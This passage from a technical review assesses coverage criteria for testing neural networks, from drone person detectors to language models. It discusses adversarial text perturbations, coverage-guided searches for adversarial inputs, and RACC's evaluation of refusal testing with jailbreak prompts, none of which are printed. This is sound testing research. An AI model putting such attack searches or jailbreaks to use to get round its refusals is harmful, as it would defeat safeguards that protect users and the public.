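SafeML, another tool on the drones, compares a sliding window of recent camera images with a reference set drawn from the detector's training images. The more the two sets differ, the lower the confidence it assigns to the detector. *Keep your Distance* (2022) explains that SafeML's distance measures use the empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the data at or below any given value.

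One such measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two of these functions. Suppose four training images have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four camera images have 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At a brightness of 0.5, the function is 50% for the training images and 0% for the camera images. No other brightness gives a larger gap, so the distance is 0.5. A statistical test checks whether chance could explain the distance, and the user sets a threshold below which the system accepts the model's output. *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes choosing this threshold as a remaining challenge.

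SafeML in this form works with any model because it doesn't use the model's internals. For the same reason, it can't show whether a change in the images affects the model. Evening light darkens every picture and raises the measured distance, even if the detector still detects every person. DeepKnowledge could in principle identify such a change as harmless, because the selected neurons might respond as they did before.

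DeepKnowledge differs less from later versions of SafeML. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a version that computes its distances from the last layer and the internal features of a neural network. DeepKnowledge would still differ because it uses a second dataset to choose its neurons.

### What the drone results measure

Nikolaou and colleagues report one test of person detection by a drone, with an uncertainty threshold of 90%. At a higher altitude, the uncertainty from SafeML, DeepKnowledge and SINADRA (a tool that estimates the risk of having missed someone) exceeded the threshold, so the drone descended. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and the search was 99.8% accurate.

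None of these figures shows how much DeepKnowledge itself contributed. Nikolaou and colleagues give no separate uncertainty for each tool, no coverage score for the detector and no result with DeepKnowledge switched off. They also don't give the accuracy before the descent, so readers can't calculate the improvement. People look larger from a lower altitude, which would help almost any detector, so a fixed rule to fly lower might have worked just as well.

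The uncertainty figure can't be a probability of error either, since an uncertainty of 75% accompanied an accuracy of 99.8%. It could still be useful if it rose whenever the detector missed someone. To test this, one would record DeepKnowledge's uncertainty estimate for every frame, have annotators mark every visible person, and check whether the detector's misses occur mostly in frames with high estimates.

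### Neuron coverage on language models

Current language models are transformers. They split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pass these through layers. In each layer, attention lets each token draw on information from others, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested neuron coverage criteria on such models. They counted the outputs of both components as neurons, along with some intermediate values, and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text.

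They first worked out which criteria were practical to compute. They kept neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and two versions of NeuraL Coverage (NLC). They also kept causality-aware coverage, which estimates how many connections between neurons appear as cause-and-effect relationships in the test data. They excluded importance-driven coverage and Neuron Path Coverage because both need relevance propagation, which they consider impractical here and limited to classifiers.

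Ren and colleagues also excluded top-k coverage because of its estimated memory use. Their estimate allows for every possible pattern of most-active neurons, but a program only has to store the patterns that occur. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) had already computed top-k coverage on language models, which also contradicts Ren and colleagues' claim to be the first to study traditional criteria on transformers. In that study, adding reworded copies of existing queries raised neuron coverage by 3.16% and the number of top-k patterns by 33.02%, although the rewording did not change what was being asked.

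Ren and colleagues' main results cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were translation, summarisation, and classifying news, sentiment, pairs of questions and logical relations between sentences. To test whether coverage responds to errors, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 copies altered by an attack, which the model got wrong, or 5,000 copies with similar small changes, which it still got right. In their example, the model's answer changes when "medicine" becomes "medicwne" but not when "How" becomes "Htow".

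The table gives the change in coverage for decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2.

| Criterion | Points added by harmless changes | Points added by successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |
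| NLC, original version | −1.9 | −1.3 |

Boundary coverage rises by over 20 points in both cases, so nearly all of the increase comes from adding unusual spellings, whether or not they cause mistakes. Missaoui and colleagues' experiment with attacked images had no comparable control. Across all the model types and settings, Ren and colleagues report an average advantage for attacks of 0.32 points in one place and 0.28 in another. Calculating it from the 33 pairs of values in their table gives 0.23.

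The average combines differing results. In the decoder-only models, attacks added more than twice as much neuron coverage as harmless changes did, but in the other two types they added hardly more. Causality-aware coverage starts at only about 2%, so even a large relative difference in it barely affects the average.

The criteria were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of far fewer texts. One set of copies was the same size as the original set and the other was larger. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, the original set scored highest, the larger set of copies second and the smaller one last. For Llama-2, boundary coverage was 45.0%, 36.2% and 26.3% respectively. Boundary coverage must depend on more than the number of inputs, since the original set scored higher than the larger set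 of copies.

Coverage scores also depend on the mix of categories in the test set. With 2,500 texts from one class, Llama-2's boundary coverage was 31.3%. Adding 2,500 more from the same class raised it to 32.7%, while adding 2,500 from another class instead raised it to 45.0%. A tester could use this to spot a one-sided test set before paying for labels, although comparing the words in the texts might show the same difference.

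Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for errors, repeatedly altering texts and keeping those that increased coverage as starting points for further changes. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial texts out of 10,000. Guiding the search by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference small enough to be chance, and guiding it by boundary coverage produced 1,815. Combining these two criteria with strong neuron activation coverage produced 2,045.

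That is a worthwhile gain if the changes preserve the meaning of the texts. The search replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words, any of which can occasionally change the right answer. Ren and colleagues report no human check of the resulting texts. *LeCov* (2024), which proposed criteria for language models, also found that coverage helped a search. The search guided by coverage had an average success rate of 76 on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 57 for the baseline methods, and 49 compared with 43 on Vicuna.

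### Adapting TKC to text

None of these studies included TKC. A tester using it on a language model would first have to decide what counts as one input. Averaging over a text, as Ren and colleagues do, gives each neuron one value but can hide a strong response to a single word. A neuron with an activation of 10 on "not" and 0 on the other 19 tokens averages 0.5. In a text twice as long, the same response averages 0.25 and might fall into a different cluster. The 2024 study instead used activations at the last token of the query, which avoids averaging but may miss responses to earlier tokens.

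DeepKnowledge has the problem of comparing two datasets with no image in common. Treating each token as an input would avoid this, because two collections of text share most of their words. However, a token's activations depend on its context, so a single average for "bank" would mix its river and financial meanings. A text of 200 tokens could also reach up to 200 cluster combinations, so long texts would raise the score more than short ones.

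Choosing the OOD text is harder. If a developer hasn't disclosed the training data, outsiders can't be sure that it excludes a given text or one much like it. Recent texts are new to the model, but a report on last week's football match may closely resemble thousands of older ones. The choice is clearer for a model fine-tuned on one task, because the tester may know the fine-tuning data. For example, film reviews could serve as the in-distribution (ID) data and product reviews as the OOD data. But the original training data might also have included many product reviews, so a neuron's similar response to both doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge transferred from one to the other.

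TKC also takes its clusters from the training data. Running a large language model on all of its training text again would take too much computation, so the tester would need a sample. Ren and colleagues had the same difficulty with criteria that need each neuron's normal range, and they describe choosing a representative sample as an open problem. A different sample could change the number of clusters per neuron and therefore the total number of combinations.

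That total already grows too fast on image classifiers. In a language model with 500,000 neurons, selecting one in 10,000 would leave 50, which have about 10¹⁵ combinations if each neuron has two clusters. A million texts could reach at most a ten-millionth of one per cent of these, so the score would always be close to zero. It would still be easy to compute, since the program only has to store the combinations that occur. Counting combinations within pairs of neurons instead would reduce the total to 4,900, from 1,225 pairs with four combinations each. This would still detect a missing combination of two features, but not of three.

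### Coverage over learned features

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor unit for describing what a test exercises. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Another language model can then label each feature from the texts that activate it.

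Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features, which they call concepts, to find what existing tests leave out. Their method works as follows:

1. Run each test question through the model and the autoencoder, and average each concept's activation over the question's tokens.
2. For each concept, add up these averages over all questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).
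3. Divide the concept's total by the mean total of all concepts.
4. Average the results over several benchmarks. A concept with a score close to zero is missing.

With s(c, i) for the average activation of concept c on question i, and K for the number of concepts, the third step is

coverage(c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / [ (1/K) · Σ_c′ Σᵢ s(c′, i) ]

Suppose a benchmark gives three concepts totals of 6, 3 and 0. Dividing each total by the mean, 3, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the score of 0 shows that the third concept is missing from the benchmark.

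Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B with ten benchmarks on facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. No benchmark covered 314 of the concepts, about 1% of the total. Some of these concerned the assistant explaining its limitations or why it needs more information, and others legal compliance. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of all concepts. Many of these omissions are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. When the researchers asked a language model which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, the share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%.

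An engineer can act more easily on a missing concept with a readable label than on a missing combination of neuron clusters. The coverage scores were also stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.025 when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random 20% of the questions each time. This stability doesn't show that the labels are right or that adding questions on the missing concepts would reveal more faults.

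The score measures the balance of a test set, so it can fall when the set grows. If new questions raise the first concept's total in the example from 6 to 12, the mean becomes 5 and the second concept's score drops from 1 to 0.6, although every question about it is still there. The method also can't find a gap in something the model has no concept for, as Bohacek and colleagues point out. This seriously limits its use for testing generalisation, since unfamiliar data may contain such things.

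The list of concepts depends on the autoencoder too, so the percentage of concepts covered is meaningful only for a particular dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger dictionaries may learn narrower, composed concepts, not just ones that smaller dictionaries lack. A test set that mentions only cooking times would fully cover a dictionary with one concept for time, but only half of a dictionary that separates cooking times from historical dates. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis with another model's autoencoder, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts.

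*Less is Enough* (2026) uses coverage of autoencoder features for a different purpose, to generate varied data. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to TKC and tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. It runs 100 harmful prompts through a model and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. It treats each direction as a safety concept and computes six scores, one of which counts pairs of concepts that the same prompt activates. The 64 concepts form 2,016 pairs, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ on–off combinations.

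Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a test set and compared their scores with five neuron criteria. The table shows the average relative increase (partly calculated from the published results) over three models on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse.

| Prompts added | Average of RACC's six scores | Average of five neuron criteria |
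|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Reworded copies | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Harmless requests, which are useless for this kind of test, raised the neuron criteria most but barely raised RACC. Choosing directions for a purpose can therefore remove much of the irrelevant variation that affects neuron coverage. But the 100 prompts that define the directions come from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, while the harmless prompts come from elsewhere. RACC may partly measure resemblance to that collection, in which case a new kind of harmful request could raise it as little as a harmless one does.

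The pair score also depends on a fixed activation threshold. On SorryBench, the original test set already covered practically all the pairs for Qwen, one of the three models, so Qwen's score could hardly rise. The same test set covered only 45% of the pairs for Vicuna. Wei and colleagues propose setting the thresholds from the 100 prompts instead. A pairwise version of TKC would not need such a threshold, because its clusters already adapt to each neuron's activations.
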